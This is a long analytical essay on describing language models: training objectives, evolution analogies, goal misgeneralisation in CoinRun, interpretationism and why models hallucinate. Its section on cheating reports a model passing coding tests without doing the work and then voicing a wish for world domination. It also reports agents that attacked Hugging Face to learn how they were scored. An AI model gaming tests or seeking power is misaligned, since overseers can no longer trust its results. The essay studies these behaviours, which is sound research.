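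The disagreement over the choice of task is more serious. Marr did consider usefulness. In *Representing shape for recognition*, Marr and Nishihara define vision as producing a description "that is useful to the viewer and not cluttered by irrelevant information". Marr's evidence from Warrington's patients also suggested that people can perceive an object's shape without knowing what to do with it. Some behaviour needs more than a cue in the current view. *A moving observer in a three-dimensional world* gives the example of an animal that retrieves an object it can no longer see, which requires some stored representation, though nobody yet knows its form. Gibson sometimes wrote as if animals perceived opportunities for action instead of the layout of their surroundings, but according to *New Approaches to 3D Vision*, present-day Gibsonians, including Warren, reject that view.

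Human vision probably performs several tasks that need different information. A person walking between two tables needs to know whether the gap is wide enough and whether they are heading into it. Recognising a mug from an odd angle requires something much closer to the description of shape Marr had in mind.

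## How far does the comparison with evolution hold for trained networks?

Natural selection favoured frogs that reproduced, but a frog snapping at a fly isn't working out how to reproduce. Several writers think the same is true of language models. Training favoured networks that predict text well, but this alone doesn't tell us what happens inside them. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that evolution's main objectives are as simple as "stay alive" and "reproduce", so a simple objective can produce complicated processing. The comparison is sound for a network's inner workings but weaker for its outputs, because training scores those directly.

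### Can a text predictor track the truth?

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) is a good example of the reasoning these writers oppose. It argues that because developers train language models from start to finish to predict tokens, any beliefs the models have are about statistical correlations between tokens. In a 2022 paper, Murray Shanahan similarly argued that the internal mechanisms of a bare language model can't be sensitive to truth, because it only models which words are likely to follow others.

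Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, reply that this overlooks the difference between an end and the means to it. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- A system that pursues one result, or that selection has shaped for it, may need something else as a means.
- The ability to tell truth from falsehood could be a useful means of predicting text.
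- So a network may track truth even if developers trained it only to predict text.

For example, an investor may care only about profit and still have beliefs about the firms she invests in.

The conclusion is only that a network *may* track truth. Levinstein and Herrmann acknowledge that selection sometimes favours having no beliefs at all. As an invented example, suppose that predators cause one in twenty of the rustles an animal hears, that fleeing uses 1 unit of energy, and that finding out what made the noise uses 2. An animal that always flees uses 1 unit per rustle. One that investigates and flees only from predators uses 2.05 on average, so selection would favour fleeing without forming a belief about the noise.

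They therefore consider it largely an empirical question whether language models have beliefs, and their tests did not find any. They trained probes to sort true statements from false ones based on the internal activity of LLaMA, a model with 33 billion weights. Probes trained without scientific statements still classified them with up to 83 per cent accuracy. But on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", the probes scored 41 per cent at best, which is worse than guessing. They had apparently detected something that accompanies truth only in simple positive sentences. The model may still have tracked truth in a form that the probes did not detect.

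Whether truth helps with prediction depends on the text. In *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, Dalla Riva (2026) works out which facts about the world an ideal predictor must keep track of. Suppose half of all towns have a railway station, and guidebooks always continue "You can get there by" with either "train" or "bus". The next word is "train" 90 per cent of the time for towns with a station and 10 per cent of the time for towns without one. A model that distinguishes the two kinds of town can achieve an average loss of 0.325 nats at that point. A model that treats them alike can do no better than predict 50 per cent for each word, which raises the loss by 0.368 nats to 0.693.

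Ignoring a fact makes a network's predictions worse if the training text ever depends on that fact. If the text depends on it very rarely, the effect is so small that a network under pressure to stay simple may ignore the fact anyway. Dalla Riva suggests that the validity of a proof and the correctness of a program have only weak effects on the next token, and that post-training can make up for this. The theorem describes the best possible predictor and doesn't show that ordinary training would find it. It also applies equally to truths and popular errors, since both affect what people write.

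### The gene's point of view

Grzankowski and colleagues, who compared language models with Play-Doh, also make an argument from biology about the gene's-eye view of evolution. On this view, which Richard Dawkins popularised in the 1970s, natural selection acts only on genes.

The first premise of Grzankowski and colleagues is that the gene-centred view of evolution leaves out too much. Genes have to work together in a genome, and some spread by making extra copies of themselves even when this disrupts the rest, so biologists also have to consider selection on whole genomes. The philosopher of biology David Hull distinguished replicators, which are copied, from interactors, such as organisms, whose dealings with the world determine which replicators spread. The second premise is that next-token prediction is similar to gene copying. A model assembles sentences and paragraphs by predicting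 tokens, but describing this process leaves out how the parts work together. Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that calling a language model "just" a next-token predictor loses explanations we need.

For example, one model might be trained to answer questions about baseball and another to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so next-token prediction alone can't explain why the first can answer questions about pitchers in the 1970s but not about whisking eggs.

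A defender of the training objective can answer that one model learned to predict text about baseball and the other to predict text about baking. The example therefore counts against people who mention only the objective, but not against McCoy and colleagues, who also considered the training text.

The biological parallel is also loose, because training doesn't copy tokens as organisms copy genes. Grzankowski and colleagues support the parallel with a formal link between evolution and reinforcement learning. In a simple learning model, a system picks responses at random, and each success makes that response more likely. The same mathematics describes how successful types of animal spread through a population, if we read the probability of each response as a type's share. For example, if two types each make up half of a population and one leaves twice as many offspring as the other, its share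 rises to two thirds in the next generation.

This fits reinforcement learning in post-training fairly well. But in pretraining, the network doesn't produce a token and then receive a reward. Only the argument's modest point about explanation still holds, since it doesn't depend on the formal link. We can know how a model assembles text and still not know why it gives good answers on one subject and bad ones on another.

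### Nested processes

In *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, published in The Argument, Kelsey Piper asked a small base model who was president in 1880. It continued in the style of a history book, with made-up details about the president. She argued that assistants such as Claude don't do this because further training has made them more than next-token predictors.

Scott Alexander responded in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) that the phrase "just a next-token predictor" is misleading even without the further training, because it confuses different levels of optimisation. He compares the levels in people and language models:

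| Level | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Outer process | Evolution favours survival and reproduction | Companies pursue profit |
| Learning | The brain learns to predict what the senses will report next | The network learns to predict the next token |
| What learning produces | Knowledge of the world and methods such as carrying the one | Probably much the same |
| Underlying machinery | Doughnut-shaped patterns of activity in cells that track location | Helical patterns that track the position in a line of text |

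Alexander's first premise is that a process can shape a system for one purpose while the system does something else. Evolution shaped human brains for reproduction, but someone doing a sum isn't thinking about reproduction, and a monk can use his brain to choose celibacy. His second premise is that training relates to a model's inner workings as evolution relates to the brain's. He concludes that a model's training to predict tokens gives us no more reason to deny that it thinks than our evolutionary history gives us to deny that humans think.

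To support the second premise, he cites research by Anthropic on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The network represents quantities, such as the number of characters so far, as positions on helices in a six-dimensional space and compares them by rotating the helices. This is good evidence that predicting a token can involve much more than looking up which tokens usually occur together. But a line break is itself a token, so the example doesn't show the network doing anything other than prediction.

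Alexander admits that the comparison with reproduction is "slightly off". It matches evolution, the outer process for people, with next-token prediction, the inner process for language models. Evolution corresponds instead to the company seeking profit, and next-token prediction to the brain's own learning. According to the theory of predictive coding, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and adjusts its connections to predict better. He uses the comparison with reproduction anyway because he thinks it is easier to teach.

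This correction matters more to the argument than Alexander suggests. If predictive coding is right, prediction shaped our brains, and they also predict all the time. The corrected comparison therefore supports calling a language model a predictor, though not *merely* a predictor. Alexander accepts this, since he says people are predictors on the same levels as language models. But his argument then depends on a theory of the brain that could be wrong, whereas nobody doubts that selection favoured reproduction.

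Dalla Riva divides the levels in a similar way. He compares the adjustments within one training run to an organism's development, and says that selection acts on whole trained models, which developers copy, fine-tune or abandon. A model's fitness would then be something like its success with developers and users, and hardly anyone would say that the model computes this success. He doesn't claim that the market for commercial models meets the conditions for Darwinian selection.

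All three arguments support the view that describing the process that shaped a system doesn't settle how to describe the system itself. None of them shows that any particular model has beliefs or goals. They are also compatible with Williams's view that training history determines what counts as success for a model, because a standard of success doesn't specify how the model meets it.

### Gradients and generations

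Training and evolution differ in what they change. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues against using human evolution to forecast a sudden jump in AI abilities. The animals of one generation go through billions of steps of learning, but what they learned is lost when they die, and selection only slightly changes the mix of traits in the next generation. Training keeps what the network has learned because it goes on adjusting the same network. *Scheming AIs* (2023) points out that evolution selects genomes that build brains, which then learn values, so a closer comparison would imagine selection acting directly on brains.

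It may seem a further difference that training calculates how to change each weight, while mutations are random. Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, argues that this contrast largely disappears at the level of a population. A standard equation in evolutionary biology, due to Russell Lande, is

Δ*z̄* = *G* ∇ ln *W̄*

Here *z̄* is the population's average for some trait, *W̄* is its average fitness, and *G* measures the heritable variation in the trait. If *G* for beak length is 4 square millimetres and the logarithm of fitness rises by 0.05 for each extra millimetre, the average beak will grow by 4 × 0.05, or 0.2 millimetres, per generation. Gradient descent changes a weight in much the same way, by multiplying the slope of the loss by a step size. Grimmer proves that, for populations that reproduce asexually, gradient descent with a certain kind of random noise added is a faithful simulation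 of evolution. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, needs a small alteration before the same result holds.

Gradient descent can adjust a weight without any rival versions of the network, but selection needs variation. If all the birds have genes for the same beak length, *G* in the equation is zero and selection can't change the beak until a mutation occurs. Grimmer's result is about how the search proceeds, so it doesn't affect Pope's main point, which is about whether the search changes genomes or the network that does the computing.

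Pope's criticism is a good reason not to base estimates about networks on evolution. For example, we can't infer from human contraception how far a network's behaviour will depart from its training objective. But the criticism does little to weaken the arguments of Levinstein and Herrmann, Grzankowski and colleagues, and Alexander, which require only that a system's workings can differ from what shaped them. The networks that learned addition and orbits are more direct evidence of this than any animal is.

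### Is the objective a better description than fitness?

An animal's fitness depends on its whole life. A frog snaps at prey thousands of times, and its reproduction also depends on herons, weather and mates, so selection can't act on each snap separately. Pretraining scores the network's probabilities at every token, so a network has much less room than a frog to do badly on its objective in individual cases.

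A base model also outputs the token probabilities that the loss scores, whereas a frog's snap is not an estimate of how many offspring it will have. The output format alone proves little, since an untrained network also outputs token probabilities. But after pretraining, those probabilities are fairly good estimates of how text continues, and researchers can check them against text the network has never seen.

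Next-token prediction is a better computational-level description of a base model than fitness is of an animal, because it defines an ideal output for every text. We can infer little about what a frog's eye or stomach does from the goal of reproducing.

This advantage shrinks after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the score usually depends on a whole response, which is closer to how natural selection acts on a whole life. Lin adds that when a model can use tools, next-token prediction can implement a policy for choosing actions. If developers reward the model for completing a long task, the score for any one token depends on hundreds of others and on how the tools respond.

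Even for a base model, the description fits only the outputs. A part of the network that tracks an Othello board affects the loss only through the parts that come after it, just as a frog's eye affects reproduction only through what the frog does. Saying that this part lowers the loss is true but uninformative, because the same is true of any other useful part. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* therefore draws its conclusion about beliefs too quickly. Although a model's outputs are predictions about tokens, some of what it represents in order to make them could be about other things.

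## Which goals can be attributed to a model under each answer?

Suppose a programmer asks an assistant to repair a program that fails its tests. The goal we attribute to the assistant depends on which of the answers compared so far we accept.

| Computational level | Goal it suggests | In the programmer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | Low prediction loss or high reward | Output of the kind that scored well in training |
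| Learned function | Whatever the outputs reliably bring about | Perhaps passing the tests, whether or not the program works |
| User's task | The user's aim | A working program |
| Simulator's rule | The aims of the character it generates | Whatever a helpful programmer would want |

Each of these attributions needs an argument, because a system can produce an outcome reliably without aiming at it.

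### From "trained to achieve X" to "has X as a goal"

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguish a system's purpose from its goal. Its purpose is what some process optimised it to do. Its goal is what the system itself optimises for, and it has one only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap has the purpose of keeping water in a bottle, but it has no goal because it does no such search. Good results alone can't establish that a system has a goal, because a network could label photographs with hardly any errors without having the goal of avoiding them.

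A network that does search may be searching for something other than what training rewarded. In one example, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. Training rewards only the light. A system that aims to press the button as often as possible will behave exactly like one that aims for as much light as possible. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp, but both systems get the same reward because training scores what a system does.

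In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI researcher Alex Turner applied similar reasoning to reinforcement learning. The essay covers methods that use rewards to adjust a system's choices directly. A simple method of this kind changes the weights by

Δθ = α *r* ∇ log π(*a*)

where θ stands for the weights, α is a step size, *r* is the reward, and π(*a*) is the probability that the network gave to the action it took. Suppose a single weight θ sets the probability of moving right in a game, which is 1/(1 + e^−θ). If θ is 0, that probability is 0.5, and the slope of its logarithm is also 0.5. If the network moves right, receives a reward of 10, and α is 0.1, then θ rises by 0.1 × 10 × 0.5, or 0.5, and the probability of moving right rises to 0.62. The reward determined the size of the change, but all it left in the network was a stronger tendency to move right.

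Turner proposed a test of whether a system seeks reward. If eating pizza earns reward, a reward optimiser would reliably choose reward without pizza over pizza without reward. The test measures behaviour, so a system could pass it without the internal search that Hubinger and colleagues require.

*When is reward ever the optimization target* records the pseudonymous writer gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Some systems learn to predict reward and then search for the action with the highest prediction. It is reasonable to call predicted reward a goal of such a system. This is compatible with Turner's claim, which covers a different class of methods. But Hubinger and colleagues note that training does not determine the predictions in unfamiliar situations, so even a system built to seek reward could instead seek something that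 used to accompany reward.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave an early demonstration in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using a simple video game called CoinRun. A character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The network receives the screen image and chooses the character's moves. It got a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. It trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

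"Get the coin" and "go to the end of the level" therefore fitted the training data equally well. A network pursuing either goal would have earned 10 on every level it completed and 0 on the rest, so more training on such levels could not have distinguished the two goals.

The researchers then tested the network on levels where the coin was in a random place the character could reach. The network still dealt competently with the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level, which no longer earned the reward. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a model in new situations competently pursues a goal other than the one training was meant to instil.

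How often this happened depended on the training levels. When the researchers placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of them, the network missed it much less often in the tests, and more random placement helped further. Even the network that had only found coins at the end during training missed fewer than it would have if it could not see them, which could mean that the coin attracted it slightly. However, *CoinRun* (2023) reported that a similar agent outperformed a comparison policy by 3.63 per cent and suggested that the agent had merely learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. A second agent in that paper kept learning from the altered levels without any reward there, and it acquired the intended goal.

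*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) also repeated the experiment. An agent that trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level learned to collect them anywhere. The reward rule was unchanged, so it alone does not determine which goal a network acquires. Someone who wants to derive goals from the training objective must also consider the training environment, as McCoy and colleagues did for mistakes.

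A network may learn an unintended goal even when its training environment separates that goal from the intended one. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded a network for reaching a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner, and the network learned to go to the corner. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, location became an imperfect guide, but the network still relied on it until the region was quite large. In another game, the network earned reward by opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained where chests were plentiful and keys scarce. When the researchers then made keys plentiful and chests scarce, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. The researchers suggest that networks tend to learn substitute goals like these when the substitutes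 are simpler than the intended goal or bring more frequent success.

### Goals read off from the learned function

"Go to the end of the level" is only one possible description of what the CoinRun network was doing, since it might have been heading for the wall there. Langosco and colleagues tested this by building levels with an end wall that the character could pass through. In all 114 cases where the network reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right, so "move right" is the better description.

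The system also included a critic, a component that estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimates were highest for positions just in front of the wall, and across 950 images they did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was present. Training for a single reward had therefore produced one component that moved the agent right and another that assigned high value to positions near the wall, and neither tracked the coin. If the goal is whatever the outputs bring about, the component that chooses the moves determines the system's goal, and the critic's high estimates near the wall do not count as a goal of the system.

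Hubinger and colleagues use the term "behavioural objective" for the objective that a system's behaviour appears to optimise. They point out that anything has one, since even a bottle cap achieves the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. Defining a model's goals as whatever its outputs reliably bring about also includes far too much, since every language model reliably uses electricity. A sensible restriction is to count only outcomes that a system would still bring about, by different means, if its circumstances changed. Moving the coin and opening up the wall tested for this.

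By this test, low loss is a poor candidate for a base model's goal. The model can predict well without pursuing low loss because pretraining, as janus pointed out, gives it no incentive to steer texts towards predictable endings.

### Goals borrowed from users and characters

A user's aim belongs to the user, whether or not anything in the model corresponds to it. One person may use a model to write fraudulent emails, and another may use it to detect them. If each user's aim were a goal of the model, the model would aim both to deceive people and to protect them.

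The attribution is better supported when the goal is written down and then guides behaviour. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses language agents, programs that store a character's description and memories as sentences and use a language model to choose what the character does. One agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. During the simulated day it held many conversations, and the party gradually took shape. Without the goal, the paper argues, little would unify those conversations. The paper also suggests that the desire might be located in a stored sentence that begins "You desire that". Deleting that sentence would presumably change the agent's behaviour without changing the model's weights, so this goal belongs to the model and its memory together.

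On the simulator view, goals of this kind come from the people and characters in the training text. *Aligning LLM-Powered Agents* points out that the same kind of training on weather data produces simulated weather, which has no goals. It concludes that the agents a language model simulates are not optimising prediction loss. A simulated chess player tries to win, even though the network learned to generate such players because doing so lowered the loss.

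### A model that learns to cheat

When a program checks a model's work to assign reward, the model can learn to pass the check without doing the work. For example, it might write a program that only returns the answers the tests expect. This looks like reward-seeking by the pizza test, since the model gets the reward without completing the task. But passing the tests and getting the reward went together throughout training, just as the end of the level and the coin did, so a model that merely tends to make tests pass would cheat in the same way. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need a situation in which the model could get the reward without passing the tests, or pass the tests without getting the reward.

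In the case mentioned earlier, training Claude to cheat on coding tasks led it to express a desire for world domination, although no user had asked for that and rewards for passing coding tests do not directly favour it. This doesn't rule out reward-seeking, since a reward-seeking system might want power to protect its supply of reward, but that explanation requires the model to take an extra step of reasoning. The persona account requires only that cheating and a wish for domination occur together in the characters people write about. The case therefore gives most support to attributing a character's aims. However, expressing a desire is only a small part of having one, and a character that talks about taking over the world might not try to do so when given the chance.

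Actions can be better evidence than such statements. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, it concluded that the agents' apparent motive was to understand how their evaluation scored them. This motive resembles reward-seeking more than a wish for world domination does, though a system could want to understand the scoring to serve another goal.

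### Whatever makes the best sense of behaviour

Interpretationism is the view that a system has a belief or desire if attributing it explains the system's behaviour well. The view doesn't require consciousness or a particular neuron for each desire. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians*, argue that if this view is right, there is evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. In *What Does ChatGPT Want?*, Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply the view to chatbots.

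Langosco and colleagues turned a similar idea into a calculation, following earlier work by Laurent Orseau and others. They compare two explanations of a path τ that a system takes. Either it is an agent pursuing some goal *R*, or it is a device that follows fixed responses *d* to what is in front of it:

*p*(τ | agent) = Σ *p*(τ | *R*) *p*(*R*)

*p*(τ | device) = Σ *p*(τ | *d*) *p*(*d*)

The first sum runs over all the goals under consideration and the second over all the devices. If the first is larger, the path counts as goal-directed, and Bayes' rule then gives the goal that fits it best.

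The researchers tested this on artificial paths across a 20-by-20 grid. Some paths went straight to where the goal had been in training, although it had since moved. The calculation gave these a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent. It gave only 0.07 to paths that wandered at random until they crossed a memorised route. The method therefore distinguishes pursuit of a wrong goal from incompetence. The researchers acknowledge that it quickly becomes impractical in larger settings, and that it is hard to decide how probable each goal should be before observing any behaviour.

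That second difficulty affects interpretationism in general. *Do LLMs have beliefs* points out that any behaviour makes sense if we attribute bizarre enough beliefs and preferences. An interpreter therefore needs a standard of what a fairly rational system would do. In the philosopher Daniel Dennett's version of interpretationism, an entity has beliefs if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as at least somewhat rational, with the beliefs it ought to have given its purposes, information and abilities.

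The post describes one way to make such a standard exact. If a model's belief about the weather guides whether it recommends an umbrella, then once we know the belief, finding out whether it is actually raining should not help us predict the recommendation. If it does help, the stated belief leaves out information the model is using. On simple decision tasks, strong language models came close to meeting this kind of condition, which supports describing them as having beliefs in those tasks.

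Interpretationists disagree with Hubinger and colleagues about where to look for a model's goals. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that methods for finding beliefs and desires inside a network are too fragile, and that researchers should ground such attributions in behaviour. Interpretationism can take account of what a system would do in new situations as well as what it has done so far. By that standard, the button-presser and the light-seeker differ from the start, even though they behave identically until someone disconnects the lamp. Researchers can't try every situation, but they may still learn from a network's internals what it would do. The internals are then evidence about the goal, whereas for Hubinger and colleagues they are part of what having a goal consists in.

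### When the prompt changes the behaviour

Prompts make interpretation difficult because a small change of wording can alter what a model appears to want. Cook, Modig and colleagues (2025) studied this with games such as the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept. Most of the models they tested favoured equal splits. To measure this, the researchers used a standard formula from economics. For a player who keeps *x* and gives away *y*, with *x* at least as large as *y*, the value of the outcome is

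*U* = *x* − β(*x* − *y*)

Here β measures how much the player dislikes being ahead. Suppose the player has 10 dollars to divide. If β is 0.3, keeping everything is worth 10 − 3, or 7, and an equal split is worth 5, so the player should keep it all. If β is 0.6, keeping everything is worth only 4, and the player should split the money. A model that always splits equally therefore behaves as if its β were above 0.5. The researchers' estimates suggest that the models dislike inequality more than people in experiments typically do.

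But those preferences could be shifted by changing the prompt, for example by hiding the social context, or by directly changing a model's internal activity. An interpretationist who had inferred a high β from one prompt could therefore make bad predictions about how the model would behave under another.

The simplest defence is that the model has one preference that takes context into account. A person may share money equally with a stranger but keep as much as possible in an abstract puzzle about numbers, and nobody would call these preferences incoherent. If hiding the social context turns the game into such a puzzle, "share fairly with other people" explains both choices. This defence works only if the change in wording makes a difference that a reasonable person would care about. If reordering the options had the same effect, adding an exception for it would reduce the supposed preference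 to a list of the model's responses, much like the objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

The choices may also not reveal desires at all. *Do LLMs Have Desires* objects to experiments that only ask a model to choose between pairs of options. People show that they value one thing over another by working harder for it, and choosing from a pair requires no work. The paper therefore looks for a test that lets the model act on its preference. If a model said it preferred poems to spreadsheets but worked no harder to get one than the other, an interpreter would have little reason to attribute the desire to it.

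Another response is to attribute the desire to something other than the model alone. *Do LLMs have beliefs* asks whether the desire belongs to the model, the model with a particular system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer supplies), or the model with a whole conversation. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to virtual entities, each tied to the memory of a conversation. He says they have "quasi-desires", meaning that we can interpret their behaviour as showing desires, whether or not those desires are real. If the model favours equal splits in one conversation and keeps the money in another, then on this view two entities have different quasi-desires, and there is no contradiction.

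A drawback of this response is that a goal found in one conversation may be weak evidence about the next. The response also fits awkwardly with training, which changes the weights that all conversations share. In the terms used earlier for tasks, a conversation's goal belongs to *f*ₛ, the part of the learned function that a particular prompt *s* picks out. To attribute a goal to the model itself, researchers would have to find it across a wide range of prompts, including ones that give the model different characters and instructions.

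## Which competences and errors does each answer recognise?

The same output can be an error under one description of a language model but not under another. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

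Under the task answer, each reply contains two errors, because the date is wrong and the model should not have given one. Under the learned-function answer, the replies contain no errors, because a system can't fail to compute the function its weights determine.

The training objective scores the model's probabilities, not the date sampled from them. Spreading the probability over the whole calendar was a good prediction for Kalai's birthday if the training text hardly ever mentioned it, and a bad one if the text mentioned it often. Einstein's birthday appears in many texts, so spreading the probability over the calendar for him would be an error on the training-objective answer too.

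On the simulator view, the standard for judging an answer depends on the character being simulated. An honest assistant who didn't know the date would say so, while a student bluffing in an exam would name one. By Shanahan and colleagues' test, the changing dates suggest that they were made up, because a character with a mistaken belief should keep giving the same date.

### Why a good predictor makes things up

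Researchers call plausible falsehoods of this kind hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining would produce them even if every statement in the training text were true.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95 per cent of birthday questions in the training text are followed by the right date and 5 per cent by "I don't know". A model must predict the answer for someone whose birthday it has never seen. Names don't reveal birthdays, so its best prediction gives "I don't know" a probability of 5 per cent and divides the rest equally among 365 dates. Its average loss is 5.80 nats, and it states a false date about 95 per cent of the time. A model that said "I don't know" 95 per cent of the time would be far more honest, but its average loss would be 8.45 nats.

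The general argument links generating statements to judging them. Let *V* be the set of valid statements, *E* the set of plausible false ones, and |*V*| and |*E*| the number of statements in each. A model can serve as a judge if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|. Kalai and colleagues imagine testing this judge on a mixture that is half valid statements, in the proportions in which they occur in text, and half falsehoods picked at random. They prove that

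rate of false statements ≥ 2 × (judge's error rate) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

Here δ is the difference between how often statements above the cut-off occur in the text and how often the model generates them.

To see why, suppose the judge accepts a share *a* of the falsehoods. The model gives each of these a probability above 1/|*E*|, so it generates them at least *a* of the time. Suppose the judge also rejects valid statements that make up a share *b* of the text. If δ is zero, the model generates statements with a probability of 1/|*E*| or less *b* of the time. Valid statements can account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of this, and the rest must be false. In total, the model generates falsehoods at least *a* + *b* − |*V*|/|*E*| of the time, where *a* + *b* is twice the judge's error rate.

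Pretraining tends to make δ small, because training can raise or lower all the probabilities above the cut-off together if that would reduce the loss. The judge can only guess at unseen birthdays, and each has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so the formula implies a high rate of false statements.

Kalai and colleagues use a method due to Alan Turing to estimate how often a model will face such questions. If a fifth of the birds a birdwatcher has recorded were the only ones of their species she saw, the chance that her next bird belongs to a new species is about a fifth. Similarly, if 20 per cent of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20 per cent of birthdays.

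Invented birthdays, like GPT-4's cipher errors, depart from the ideal that the objective sets. A model that exactly matched the distribution of error-free text would never state an invented birthday, but it would need an impossibly large amount of training data. The argument also applies to any model fitted to the distribution of text, whether or not it predicts one token at a time.

Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text contains only valid statements, so they don't have to choose between truth and agreement with the text. An earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala chooses agreement with the text. As *Innovation* (2026) explains, it defines a fact as any statement that can occur in the distribution of documents. A model trained on Wikipedia then hallucinates exactly when it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia, so a true statement missing from Wikipedia would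 count as a hallucination, while an error copied from it would not. This standard is sensible for a text predictor, but someone who asks for a person's birthday wants the true date.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Post-training could in principle remove hallucinations. A program that answered a fixed set of questions from a database, used a calculator for sums and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate. It would predict text poorly, but the user of an assistant doesn't need it to predict text well.

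Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist because of how people grade models. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Guessing is then always the better strategy, since even a random guess at someone's birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this kind of grading.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. With a threshold of 0.9, the deduction is 9 points. A model that is 80 per cent sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9, or −1 point, if it answers, so it should say "I don't know". One that is 95 per cent sure can expect 0.95 − 0.05 × 9, or 0.5 points, and should answer. The task now includes judging when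 to answer, so guessing below the threshold is an error even if the guess is right.

Other scoring rules reward people for reporting exactly how confident they are. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes one that pays 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if a claim is true and 1 − *x*² if it is false, where *x* is the stated confidence. Someone who is 30 per cent sure of a claim can expect to earn 79 cents by saying so, but only 30 cents by claiming to be certain of it. The cross-entropy loss has the same property for tokens, which is why the best prediction for "tea" and "coffee" was 70/30. Pretraining therefore favours accurate probabilities over the confident guesses that right-or-wrong grading rewards.

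Results for GPT-4 fit this contrast. Its probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but less closely afterwards. But that change could have other causes, and the explanation of post-training is mainly an argument about incentives. That argument applies most directly to reinforcement learning with checked answers, where the reward is 1 or 0. A benchmark affects training only if developers choose models or methods by their scores on it.

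### Competence and performance

Someone who can add may still get a sum wrong when tired. Following the linguist Noam Chomsky, researchers call the underlying ability competence and what a person does on a particular occasion performance. To apply this distinction, we have to specify which function the person is competent to compute. The wrong sum is a lapse in performance if that function is addition, but it matches the person's competence if the function is "addition, except when tired".

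The linguist Roni Katzir denied that the distinction applies to language models. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) reports his argument that a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence. People can recover from a misreading if they have more time, but Katzir thought more time would not help a language model.

Models that reason before answering do use more time, and in the tests on nested sentences this greatly improved Claude's scores on the hardest questions. Katzir's supporters can answer that each token still comes from the same fixed function, and only the text given to it has grown. But "competence" then just means the learned function, including every mistake.

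Hu and Levy suggest identifying a model's competence with the probabilities it gives to sentences, and its performance with what it does when prompted. To test whether the two differ, they compared probabilities measured directly with answers to questions. For example, one can give a model "The keys to the cabinet" and check whether "are" is more probable than "is", or quote those words and ask which word is most likely to come next. A model that could report its own predictions perfectly would give the same probabilities both times.

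They tested six models, from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families, in four experiments:

- The models predicted the last word of a sentence.
- They chose the more plausible of two endings, such as "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview".
- They judged whether a single sentence was good English.
- They chose the better of two sentences, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied".

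Measuring a model's probabilities directly nearly always gave better results than prompting it with a question. The two methods agreed less as the questions became less like predicting the next word. Models that did better than chance also did better when they could compare two sentences than when they judged one alone. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a question about language is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. The models they tested are old, and the prompts included no worked examples. Such examples might have brought the results of the two methods closer.

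The experiments don't establish that probabilities are the model's real competence. The probabilities and the model's answers to questions are both values of the same learned function for different inputs. Treating the probabilities as the competence assumes that the task we care about is modelling English sentences, which is close to the training objective. A teacher who wants a model to mark pupils' grammar cares about its answers to questions, and a model that answers them badly lacks the competence she needs.

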